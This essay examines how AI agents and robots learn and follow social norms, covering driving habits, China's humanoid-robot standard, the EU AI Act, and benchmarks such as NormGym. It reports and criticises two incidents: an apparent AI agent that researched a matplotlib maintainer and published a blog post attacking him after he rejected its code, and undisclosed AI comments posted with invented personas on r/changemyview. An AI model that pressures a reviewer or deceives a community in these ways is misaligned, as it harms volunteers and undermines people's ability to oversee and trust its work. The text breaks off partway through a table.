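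A company that thinks a traffic law is too strict can also ask lawmakers to change it. Tesla's seven conditions would make a fair first draft of a law permitting slow rolling stops. Lawmakers could then ask how often the sensors miss a cyclist, and pedestrians would know what to expect. Tesla instead put the function into its cars first, and so decided to allow rolling stops on behalf of everyone who used the same junctions.

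### Which habits a machine should copy

The table applies these arguments to six habits.

| Habit | Does it break the law? | Who gains | Who bears the risk | Should a driverless car copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edging forward to see or to turn | Usually not | The passenger and the drivers behind | Oncoming drivers, slightly | Yes |
| Letting another driver go first | No | The other driver | Almost nobody | Yes, as often as local drivers do |
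| Crossing a double line to pass a stopped truck | Yes, read strictly | Everyone stuck behind | Oncoming drivers | Only if the way is clear and waiting would block the road |
| Rolling through a stop sign | Yes | The passenger and the driver behind, by seconds | Anyone the sensors missed | No |
| Keeping up with speeding traffic | Yes | The passenger and impatient drivers | Everyone nearby | No |
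| Passing a stopped school bus | Yes | The passenger | Children | Never |

The answer is different for yielding and speeding because a driver who yields gives something up, while one who speeds puts others at risk. The law sets a maximum speed and determines who has priority, but it rarely forbids drivers to go slower or let someone else through. A car can therefore follow most local habits of yielding without breaking the law.

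In Pittsburgh, for example, drivers at a newly green light often let the first oncoming car turn left ahead of them, although that car is supposed to wait. A driverless car going straight can allow this, and should at least expect it, because the other driver may turn without looking. When the driverless car is turning left, it should wait unless the oncoming driver has clearly given way.

Yielding too much also causes trouble. A car that always waits at a four-way stop confuses drivers who expect it to take its turn, which was a fair complaint about older Waymos. The cars could legally become more assertive by taking their turn.

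Speeding to match traffic does less to prevent surprises than it first seems to. Suppose traffic on a freeway moves at 75 mph and a driverless car keeps to the 65 mph limit in the slow lane. A driver 100 metres behind closes the gap at 10 mph and has about 22 seconds to notice and change lanes. Overtaking is annoying and carries some risk, but the slower car is less surprising than a sudden stop would be. The driverless car would also need about a third more distance to brake at 75 mph than at 65, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

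Driving habits also differ between countries. Waymo is expanding to Munich, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026). Its safety figures cover 270 million miles to June 2026 in five American cities, so they can't show how well its driving habits will work in other countries. German drivers at an unmarked junction give way to the car on their right, whereas Americans at an all-way stop go in order of arrival. A Waymo in Munich has to adopt the German practice, which is also the law there, because a mistake about whose turn it is can cause a crash.

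A driverless car has much less reason to copy local attitudes to breaking the rules. Germans and southern Italians may disagree about Valentini's driver at the deserted red light. But a driverless car can wait there in Naples as well as in Munich, because there is nobody around to be surprised.

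## Norms that apply only to machines

Police in California can send a notice to the maker of a driverless car, a procedure that doesn't exist for human drivers. Governments and online communities are writing more rules like this, which bind only machines and the people who make or run them. An AI agent can't learn these rules by copying people, because people have no occasion to follow them. For example, forum members don't announce that they are human, so an agent that copies them won't say that it is an AI, and may break a rule that requires it to.

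### China's plan for humanoid robots

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2026), a robot that is switched on would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot. It would need the user's active confirmation before any intimate physical contact. The standard would restrict excessive emotional companionship and ban robots from encouraging users to depend on them emotionally. Users would also be able to turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch.

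Robots would also have to protect privacy automatically in intimate settings, encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within set times. Each would carry a unique code that nobody could alter. The code is meant to link any ethics incident to whoever is responsible (Stan, 2026, *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*).

None of this is in force. The ministry is taking comments from 3 to 9 December on a plan to write this standard and eight others on matters such as electrical and mechanical safety. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026) gives an 18-month drafting cycle, so the final text may not appear before the middle of 2028. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. The plan is part of a larger programme that also includes standards on ethics and social impact,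 according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

Some of these requirements would be strange if they applied to people. If a neighbour visits an old man every afternoon and he comes to depend on her, most people would call her kind. But she can spend only so much time with him, because she gets tired and has a family of her own. A robot can be attentive all day and night, and its maker may profit from his attachment. Human norms of kindness don't limit such attention, but the Chinese plan would limit it for machines.

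The rule on touch is also stricter than ordinary manners. People often infer consent, as when a crying resident leans towards a carer and the carer puts an arm around her. A robot may misread the same movement, so it makes sense for it to ask first, though less so when it needs to catch someone who is falling. The rule's effect will depend largely on how the final standard defines intimate contact.

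Constant reminders that a robot is a machine could break a local norm if the robot spoke them aloud in a library or during a television programme. A light or a badge would avoid this. The reminders would help most in places like a care home, where a resident with dementia may forget within minutes that the robot isn't a person.

### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

The European Union requires less than China plans to, but its disclosure rules, in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, have applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that companies that provide chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the context. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) notes that Article 50 also determines how AI agents identify themselves.

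Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do so. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Subject | China's planned standard | Article 50 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | Humanoid robots | AI systems that talk to people, generate content, or read emotions or biometrics |
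| Saying that it is a machine | For as long as the robot is on | Required unless obvious |
| Emotions | No encouraging dependence, and a one-touch off switch | People must know when a system is reading their emotions |
| Intimate contact | Only after the user confirms | Not covered |
| Status | A plan, open for comment until 9 December 2026 | In force since 2 August 2026 |

A metal humanoid pushing a trolley probably falls under the European exception because it is obviously a machine. The Chinese plan would still have it identify itself. The European rule protects people from mistaking a machine for a person, but people can become attached to a robot even when they know what it is. Reminders may do little to prevent this, which is a good reason to regulate the robot's behaviour as well.

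Readers online can seldom tell whether a person or a machine wrote a comment. Online communities have made their own rules for machines, and two incidents show that agents can break them in different ways.

### Secret AI comments on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The forum had 3.8 million members in 2025. It had extensive rules to keep discussions civil, and it did not allow undisclosed AI comments.

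Researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments on Reddit anyway, to test whether AI could change people's minds. Willison (2025) reports that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts, and that researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments, or about 14 a day. Some were written in the voices of invented people, including a male survivor of sexual assault and a Black man who disagreed with Black Lives Matter, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*.

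The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them, calling this a "disclosure step" (Ho, 2025). They admitted breaking the forum's rules and apologised, but said the subject was important enough to justify the experiment, "even if it meant disobeying the rules".

In late April 2025, the moderators told members about what they called an unauthorized experiment. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" and, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, began making formal legal demands of the researchers. The university stood by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

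The invented lives also broke an ordinary norm, since a person who pretended to have survived an assault would have done wrong too. The rule about machines also forbids an undisclosed AI from posting a polite, relevant comment with no made-up biography, even though the forum would have welcomed the same comment from a person.

Better manners would not have helped either. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports a finding that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than people's. An agent that imitated the forum's most successful comments more closely would have deceived members more effectively.

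The researchers had a scientific reason for secrecy, because people may read a comment differently if they know an AI wrote it. But they could have asked the moderators first, or recruited volunteers who agreed to join a forum where some members might be machines. The importance of the question doesn't explain why they studied this forum's members without asking them.

The sanctions fell on people and their university, where they could have some effect. The harm to the forum is harder to repair. Members now know that a research team ignored the rule for four months, so they may wonder whether anyone lived the personal stories they read. The moderators can't restore members' confidence in one another just by repeating the rule.

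### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it, and people download it about 130 million times a month. Outsiders can propose changes to the code, which a maintainer reviews.

In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a code change to a software project. Willison (2026) reports that the change responded to a request for a minor speed improvement, which the project had labelled "Good first issue". The account was apparently an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets agents act across the internet with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, one of the project's volunteers, closed the proposal.

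The project required a human in the loop for any new code who could demonstrate an understanding of the changes. Shambaugh explained this rule in a post quoted by jmason (2026) in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and said a surge of low-quality contributions made with coding agents had made it necessary. This task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

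The agent answered with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. The Decoder reports that it had first looked into his background. The post accused him of gatekeeping and complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. It also called him a hypocrite for accepting his own changes, which made code 25% faster, while refusing one that made it 36% faster (HackerNoon's *Open Source's First Cyber Bully*).

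Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published on The Shamblog. Nobody could identify the agent's operator at first, but the operator later came forward. The news site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the affair because it contained quotes that an AI had made up.

It is uncertain how much the agent did by itself. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. This matters a great deal for how much to blame the operator for the attack. It matters less for the project's rule, because no human had vouched for the code, regardless of who had the idea for the blog post.

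The agent broke two kinds of norm. It submitted code without a human who understood it, which broke a rule that applies only to machines. It also dug into a volunteer's past because he had declined a contribution, which would have been bad behaviour from anyone. The second breach may do more to change how maintainers work, because it gives them a new reason to hesitate before enforcing the first rule. Refusing a contribution used to take a few minutes, but it may now also lead to a public attack, which software can write quickly.

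### Rules for machines are local too

The two communities were protecting different things. In Zurich, people reviewed the comments but did not tell readers that an AI had written them. The matplotlib agent was fairly open about being an AI but had nobody behind it who could explain the code. An agent that always disclosed that it was an AI would have complied with r/changemyview's ban on undisclosed AI comments but still broken matplotlib's rule.

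Long before language models, English Wikipedia required people to get approval before running automated editing programs and to use separate accounts marked as bots. This approach suits a project that wants some automated editing but needs to know who is responsible for it.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has the reverse problem. 404 Media found that people there were passing off a huge amount of human activity as impressive AI behaviour. Visitors come to the site to see what agents do, so a person who passes as an agent misleads them much as the Zurich accounts misled r/changemyview.

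A developer therefore can't meet all these rules with one setting, such as a label on every message. The agent has to look for a community's policy on machines before it takes part, even if it knows how the human members behave.

### Why communities treat machines differently

The matplotlib agent's slogan was "Judge the code, not the coder". If the code was good, why should it matter who wrote it?

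One reason for a norm limiting code contributions from agents is that someone has to review them. Suppose a typical change takes a person four hours to write and a maintainer half an hour to review. Ten people working eight-hour days produce 20 changes, which take ten hours to review. An agent that needs six minutes per change can produce 240 in a day, which take 120 hours to review. Even if every change is an improvement, a handful of volunteers can't keep up. Projects could let anyone contribute because the effort of writing code limited how much they received.

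Maintainers could also use AI to review the code, and this reason will weaken if they come to trust its reviews. They would still have to decide how much unread code to accept into a library that many people depend on.

On a discussion forum, the larger problem is that one actor can appear to be many people. Someone who reads five replies from strangers assumes they reflect five people's experience and judgment. If all five come from one research team, she has counted one source five times. Human users can open extra accounts too, but writing convincingly as dozens of different people used to take more time than most had.

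The slogan also assumes that the project wanted the fastest code. Projects label tasks as good first issues to give newcomers something manageable to do while they learn how the project works, much as a teacher sets an essay to help students learn. Some of those newcomers may stay and become maintainers. An agent that takes one of these tasks may improve the library slightly, but it leaves one fewer task for newcomers to learn from.

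The case for reserving some easy tasks for people gets stronger as agents improve, because better agents will use up those tasks faster. By contrast, a ban that rests only on the poor quality of machine-written code becomes hard to defend once the code is good.

Finally, a human contributor usually has a reputation to protect. Someone who uses her own name when she attacks a volunteer may be unwelcome on other projects too. An agent's account can belong to an unknown owner, who can abandon it and open another. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* suggests that if agents began writing articles or exams for actuaries, the profession would quickly identify and discipline whoever had made them. That is plausible for a profession whose members qualify under their own names, but a software project that accepts work from strangers has much less power over them.

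China's unalterable codes would address the same problem for robots by linking each machine to someone accountable for it. Such a code is harder to attach to software, because its owner can copy it or restart it under another name. A community may do better to register the operators of online agents, as Wikipedia did with its bots.

Except for reserving tasks for beginners, these reasons concern things that agents tend to do, some of which people can do too. A company that pays a hundred people to post under false names causes a forum much the same trouble as the Zurich team did. Communities could therefore limit the number of contributions per person and require each account to belong to someone identifiable. Those rules would deal with both careless operators and paid crowds, and an agent with a known owner could comply by staying within the limit.

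### When an agent acts for a person

Separate rules for machines are harder to justify when the machine represents someone. Suppose a woman with a severe tremor can't type for long, so she tells her agent what she thinks about rent control, and the agent writes it up and posts it on a forum. If the moderators delete the post because software wrote it, they silence her. People already have lawyers, interpreters and friends speak for them, so she could argue that she has a right to use an agent in the same way.

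Nearly every agent acts for somebody, so if acting for a person exempted an agent from a ban, people could get around almost any ban. There is also no sharp boundary between helping a person write and writing in their place. Software may correct a person's spelling, translate their post, draft it from their notes, or choose which side to argue. A ban on "AI comments" that covered all of these would exclude many people whose contributions nobody minds, and they would have good reason to ignore it.

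But people don't have a general right to send a representative. A neighbour may collect someone's parcel but may not take her driving test for her. Whether a representative is acceptable depends on what the activity is for. If a forum exists so that people can exchange the views they hold, the woman's post serves that purpose because the view is hers, while a post in which the agent chose the view does not. On matplotlib, a beginner who sends an agent to do a beginner's task defeats the purpose of the task, even if he wants the credit.

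Matplotlib's rule also offers a way to avoid arguing over how much AI help is too much. It requires that a person understand the change, whoever or whatever wrote it. A maintainer can check this by asking the contributor why a line is there and what would happen without it. The contributor may pass these questions to an AI, so the test isn't foolproof, but it is more practical than trying to detect machine-written code, and it lets people use whatever help they need.

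On a forum, the nearest equivalent is a label saying that an AI wrote the post for a member who has approved it. This works only if the label does the member little harm. If readers skip labelled posts or moderators treat them as spam, honest members lose their audience, and members who leave the label off will probably not be caught. The r/changemyview moderators found out about the experiment from the people running it. A forum that wants disclosure should therefore give labelled posts the same chance as any others. It should also allow everyone to get help with language, so that the woman with the tremor doesn't have to tell strangers about her medical condition before she can discuss rent.

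Her claim to be represented by an agent covers only what she is entitled to do herself. She may not post under thirty names, pretend to have survived an assault or harass a moderator who removes her comment, so she can't authorise her agent to do these things either.

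## Learning an unfamiliar community's norms

A software project can post its policy on AI contributions where an agent will find it, but most of a community's norms are unwritten. An agent may already know some of them, such as how to queue or behave at the table, because its training data covers them. But that data doesn't include the fact that one resident of a particular care home always has the chair by the window. To learn such a norm, the agent has to watch what people there do and how they react to one another.

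Normative competence is the ability to work out from a group's behaviour and sanctions what it permits, and to act accordingly. Familiar norms are a poor test of it, because a model that waits its turn may be relying on its training rather than on what it observes in the group. NormAct uses familiar norms, so it measures a different skill. To isolate learning, researchers invent rules that no model can have read about, such as a ban on moving on odd-numbered turns. They choose silly rules because a model might guess a useful rule from its purpose. Real groups also enforce silly rules, so this method is less artificial than it sounds.

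### Inferring a norm from what people do

Probability theory gives a standard for how a newcomer should learn norms. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) gives the example of a stranger in a foreign cafeteria with a tray-return station at the far end and no signs. One person carries a tray across the room to return it. Another leaves a tray on the table, and a third person loudly tells them off.

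Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each event should change the stranger's belief. Let N be the hypothesis that the cafeteria has a norm of returning trays, and E the event. Then:

P(N | E) = P(E | N) × P(N) ÷ P(E)

An event raises the probability that a norm exists if the event is more likely with the norm than without it. The table shows this calculation for the three events, using invented numbers and a stranger who starts out 20% sure that the norm exists.

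| What the stranger sees | Probability if the norm exists | Probability if it doesn't | Belief in the norm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person returns a tray | 0.9 | 0.3 | 43% |
| The second person leaves a tray | 0.1 | 0.7 | 10% |
| The third person objects | 0.3 | 0.02 | 62% |

A belief of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Returning a tray is three times as likely if the norm exists, so the odds rise to 3 to 4, or 43%. The objection has the largest effect, because people seldom tell someone off when there is no norm. If the third person had stayed silent, the stranger's belief would have fallen only from 10% to 7%, because people often don't object to violations.

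Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans to judge similar stories about trays and litter. Participants' belief in the norm fell when they learned of a violation and rose again when an onlooker objected, as in the table.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built software agents that reason in this way. The agents live in a simulated orchard, where they eat apples and have to keep a river clean so that more apples grow. A newcomer learns the norms as follows:

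1. It starts with a list of 68 possible norms and gives each a low probability.
2. For each norm on the list, it works out how agents who want apples would probably act if that norm were in force. Breaking a norm counts as a cost to them, so violations are unlikely.
3. It compares this with what the others do, and raises or lowers the norm's probability by Bayes' rule.
4. It obeys the norms that have become probable enough.

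The newcomer assumes that everyone shares the same norms, so it can combine evidence about a norm from different agents. One agent's taste for apples, however, is weak evidence of another's.

In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. One forbade taking apples from another agent's territory, and another required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% polluted. After 300 steps, the newcomer had learned an average of 83% of the real norms, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. But on average only 32% of the norms it had learned were real, which works out to about four of the five real norms and about nine that did not exist.

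The newcomer inferred some false norms from coincidences. The cleaners kept the river from becoming more than 55% polluted, so nobody ever walked about when pollution was above that level, and the newcomer concluded that doing so was forbidden. Other false norms closely resembled real ones. If agents clean the river at 30% pollution, their behaviour also fits a rule about 40%, and because the newcomer updated its belief in each rule separately, the same evidence made it more confident in both. The newcomer also missed a real norm requiring farmers to pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers often failed to pay because they had to chase the cleaner first, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that no such norm existed.

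Sanctions might have prevented some of these mistakes, for instance if somebody had scolded a farmer who didn't pay, but the experiment included none.

The method also needs a list of possible norms in advance, which nobody could write for a care home. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model could help by stating norms in ordinary words and judging whether someone's behaviour complies, so it matters how well language models infer norms themselves.

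### Two hundred steps in a strange café

The most direct evidence comes from NormGym, the test by Li and colleagues in which a model controls a newcomer to a simulated place. The place is a grid of squares with six to ten agents on it, each wearing an orange, green or blue shirt that marks its social group. The newcomer has two goals in order, such as taking a seat and then leaving. It can see everything except the norm. In symbols:

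- n* is the hidden norm, which stays the same throughout.
- w is 1 if n* permits an agent's move and 0 if it doesn't.
- ω = 1 − w is the sanction. When ω is 1, a red cross appears on the agent for one step, and everyone can see it.
- The newcomer's reward at each step is its task reward minus λω, where ω is its own sanction and λ is 20 points.

The newcomer gets 10 points for each goal and loses 0.1 points per step and 5 for each collision it causes. A single violation wipes out the reward for both goals, so the newcomer never gains by breaking the norm. It can still walk through a forbidden door, and the cross appears afterwards, so it has to distinguish permitted actions from those that are merely possible.

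The test is much easier than a real first day at work in one respect, because a cross that appears immediately on the right agent is a far clearer signal than a frown or gossip.

In the first phase, the newcomer spends 200 steps in a café. Simple programs control the other agents. All but one follow the norm, and the exception occasionally breaks it so that the newcomer can observe violations. At every step, the model receives a picture and a written description, chooses a move, and records its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

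In the second phase, the model can no longer revise its last guess. For each norm, it does three new runs in the café and three in a place it has not seen, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues designed these runs so that taking the shortest route always breaks the norm. They count a run as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without any violations, so a newcomer that stands still to avoid violations also fails.

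The 50 norms belong to four families. For each family, the table gives an example and the two best models' rates of joint success in the café.

| Family | Number of norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue starts one step to the left, then runs straight back from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% |
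| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door, blue by the right door | 30.3% | 48.5% |

Overall, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of runs in the café, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. None of the four smaller open models exceeded 3.3%. Opus 5 also succeeded in 51.3% of runs in unfamiliar places, so it had mostly learned the norm rather than the café's floor plan.

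The errands were easy, and Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm in words, its joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7%. It could follow the norms well once it knew them, so most of its failures came from not working them out.

People scored 88.0%, counting only the best result for each norm. Li and colleagues recruited 50 people, who tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. If every attempt had an even chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 94% of the time. The score shows that people can learn these norms, which is all that Li and colleagues wanted to establish, but a typical person may have done much worse.

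Li and colleagues also trained small neural networks from scratch by trial and error, with a million practice steps for each norm. Without penalties, one type of network reached every goal in the café but usually broke the norm on the way. With penalties for violations and collisions, it reached only 10.7% of its goals and spent more than half its steps waiting. It seems to have learned that moving leads to penalties, but not which moves do. A care robot that responded to disapproval this way would be useless, even though it offended nobody.

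### A wrong guess that survived 173 counterexamples

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, although the newcomers kept breaking norms and getting crosses. The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw someone else get a cross, and hardly at all after it saw others behave acceptably. Most of the human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own mistakes.

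In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had guessed by step 40 that agents must not move when they were within six squares of someone from another group. Between then and step 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves, none of which got a cross. Despite this evidence, it revised its guess only at step 96, after one of its own moves got a cross.

In NormGym every violation draws a cross, so a single unpunished move that broke the guessed rule should have refuted the guess. Even if one violation in ten went unpunished, a learner who was 99% sure of the rule should, by Bayes' rule, be only 9% sure after three such moves.

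Part of the problem may be the information the models were given. According to an appendix by Li and colleagues, the written memory covered the last ten steps, noting whether the newcomer had received a cross, plus up to five older steps on which it had received one. The memory recorded only the positions of other agents, whose crosses appeared only in the current picture. The models therefore had a better record of their own mistakes than of anyone else's. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 173 moves came at about three per step, so a typical picture alone showed enough evidence to reject the guess.

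The models' final guesses also included spurious rules, which were neither part of the true norm nor implied by it. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify each rule in these guesses, and it labelled 43% of those from Opus 5 as spurious. For one norm about the shape of a queue, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a compulsory route to the exit and several areas to keep out of.

Yet Opus 5 had the highest score. An invented restriction may only make the newcomer walk further, and joint success doesn't depend on the length of the route. Such a restriction would matter more in a care home, where a robot that wrongly believed it must never cross the middle of the room would take longer to bring people drinks.

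### A discussion that shuts newcomers out

Wynn and colleagues, some of whom also worked on NormGym, studied sanctions that are harder to interpret. In *Reading the Room*, a newcomer joins two established agents who discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The two have a hidden norm about how to write a message. If the newcomer's last message followed it, they share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer answer correctly. If it didn't, they reply "No response," so the newcomer loses their help without any hint of what it did wrong.

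Most of the 48 norms required something easy to check, such as a lightning-bolt emoji, exactly three paragraphs or a greeting at the start. Ten involved made-up words. For example, one required everyone to write "drendal" in place of "and".

Each run covered 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion on each. The newcomer was Google's Gemma 3, a small model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It mostly watched at first and took part more as the run went on.

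With only a record of its last ten discussions, the newcomer failed to learn. It rarely followed the norm and got fewer than 30% of the questions right. A much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, also largely failed to follow the norms with memory alone. Wynn and colleagues then added a norm-learning module, a separate component that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

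- Direct Edit shows a model past conversations and tells it to make the newcomer's message consistent with their patterns. It never states a rule.
- Infer + Edit asks the model to summarise the rule in a sentence or two, then to edit the message to fit it.
- Contrastive compares the members' messages with messages from the newcomer that got no useful reply, and looks for the difference that explains the refusals.
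- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each member seems to think the norm is and how strongly that member enforces it, along with the newcomer's own doubts. It combines these into a single guess.

All four helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit was the most reliable and followed the norm about 61% of the time on average. Infer + Edit depended heavily on the model inside the module, following the norm 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If the model guessed the wrong rule in the first stage, the second stage still applied it.

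More elaborate reasoning about other minds added little in a smaller trial with six norms and Qwen3 8B. The newcomer followed the norm 20.0% of the time with Theory of Mind, and 21.1% with an extra stage that estimated what the members thought of the newcomer.

Norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, were the easiest. Those that required a word an exact number of times were among the hardest, because the module had to keep count through the whole message. Some failures were unrelated to difficulty. When the norm required messages to begin with an invented word, Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B complied 62% of the time for "gramblix" but less than 2% of the time for "zorbax". A learner that had learned the rule "begin with this word" should do about equally well with either.

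### Copying habits along with the rule

People in a group have personal habits as well as shared norms. If everyone in an office signs emails with their first name and one colleague also writes in lower case, a newcomer should sign with a first name but can ignore the lower case. Copying individuals' harmless habits along with the rules the group enforces is called over-imitation.

Wynn and colleagues gave individual community members habits that nobody enforced. The better a module and its model followed the norm, the more they also copied these habits. Many of these pairs copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which give more weight to sanctions, still copied the habits, but somewhat less.

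The rules the modules wrote down also confuse norms with habits. In one run the norm was to include a lightning bolt, while a star and the words "side" and "velmish" were only habits. Theory of Mind's rules required all four in every message and gave each a made-up purpose, with the lightning bolt marking paragraphs and the star marking secondary points in lists. In another run the norm was a star, but Contrastive identified "velmish", a habit, as the norm instead.

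Children over-imitate too, because they tend to assume that an adult's seemingly pointless action is something people are supposed to do. But they are selective. Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying left them worse off.

Wynn and colleagues therefore limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet, so that copying these habits would leave less room for anything else. They told both the newcomer and the module about the limit. Both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply in nearly every combination of module and model, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. For Gemma 4 31B, previously the best at following norms, both fell by more than half.

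Wynn and colleagues conclude that the apparent norm learning was indiscriminate imitation. Direct Edit's instructions partly explain its result, since a model told to match the patterns in a conversation has good reason to include everyone's habits. This explanation doesn't apply to Contrastive or Theory of Mind, where the model was told to find the smallest rule that would explain the evidence.

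The cost experiment may also overstate how much copying took place. Language models often use some of the habits that add length, such as numbered steps and bullet points, without being prompted.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues also tested for mere imitation and got a more encouraging result. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit, which was leaving by the same door in some runs and pausing after each step in others. GPT-5.6 Sol still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the hidden norm.

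It did worse on the other two, which both forbade a particular door. In one of these runs, the habit did affect the model's guess. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed the pauses to rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast:

| | NormGym's test with habits | The debate study |
|---|---|---|
| Models that had to infer the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano, inside the modules |
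| Norms | Eight that the model had already learned perfectly | A selection from the 48 norms, whether or not the module did well on them |
| Sanction | A cross, immediately after a single move | "No response" to a whole message |
| Who had the habit | All the other agents | Individual members |
| What counted as failure | Breaking the norm or missing a goal | Copying any habit |

Model strength is the obvious candidate explanation, since small models learned almost nothing in NormGym either. But in the debate study, the models that followed norms best also copied most, so a stronger model might just copy more skilfully. Running GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 through the debate test with habits would help settle this, but nobody has done so yet.

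The form of the sanction probably matters a great deal to how easily an agent can learn a norm. If a cross appears after one step to the left, the agent can tell that the step was wrong, whereas a refusal to answer a 150-word message could be about any word, symbol or paragraph break in it. The debate study is closer to ordinary life in having this ambiguity.

In NormGym, a newcomer that copied the pauses would lose a fraction of a point per step but still count as fully successful, whereas the debate study would have counted every copied pause against it. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect scores therefore show that the pauses did not make it break the norm, but it may still have copied some of them.

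The instructions also differed, which affects the debate newcomer's failure with memory alone. In NormGym, the newcomer is told that a social norm may apply and that its goal is to infer that norm. Without a module, the debate newcomer is told nothing about a norm and is only encouraged to restart the conversation if others won't engage.

Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) found in *LoSoNA* that such a hint can make a large difference. They gave eight models 38 invented group chats, each with an unstated norm that its members follow, and had the models write the next message. In one group, for example, friends might answer bad news with a practical suggestion rather than sympathy. There are no sanctions, so a model can learn the norm only from what the others have written.

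Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the chats when asked only to reply, and in 81.6% when told that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2%. But the average for all eight models rose only from 33.2% to 46.1%, and one model, Mistral Medium 3.1, did worse with the hint. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 38 chats. Gemini's score needs particular caution because a Gemini model judged the answers.

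The best models thus seem to be much better at finding a norm than at suspecting that there is one. A developer can easily tell an agent to look for local norms, and this may help a lot. The lack of such a hint can't explain the over-imitation, however, because the instructions for Infer + Edit, Contrastive and Theory of Mind all told the model that a norm existed. A hint may even encourage a model to see norms where there are only habits, but Winiarek and colleagues did not test for that.

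*SCENE* (2026) describes a group-chat test that is closer to a real first day in a new community, because the agent also sees how the others respond to its mistakes and whether they accept what it does next.

NormGym and the debate study had different results, but in both, the learner kept a false rule despite having enough evidence to drop it. A newcomer can tell that a practice is optional when somebody leaves it out and nothing happens. In the debate, one member used a star and another did not, and the two went on sharing their reasoning. In NormGym's café, agents broke GPT-5.6 Sol's imaginary rule 173 times without getting a cross.

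### Trying to train the skill

Li and colleagues also tried to teach normative competence to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the 50 norms and tested it on the other 17, which came from the same four families. If it had learned to infer norms, it should do better on norms it had not been trained on.

They compared four training tasks. In each, the model was given a moment from a run and what had happened before it, and was rewarded for a correct answer.

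| Training task | What the model had to do | Accuracy on the task, before and after training | Joint success on unseen norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 0.0% |
| Norm Selection | Pick the hidden norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Compliant Action | Choose an efficient move that the norm permits | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
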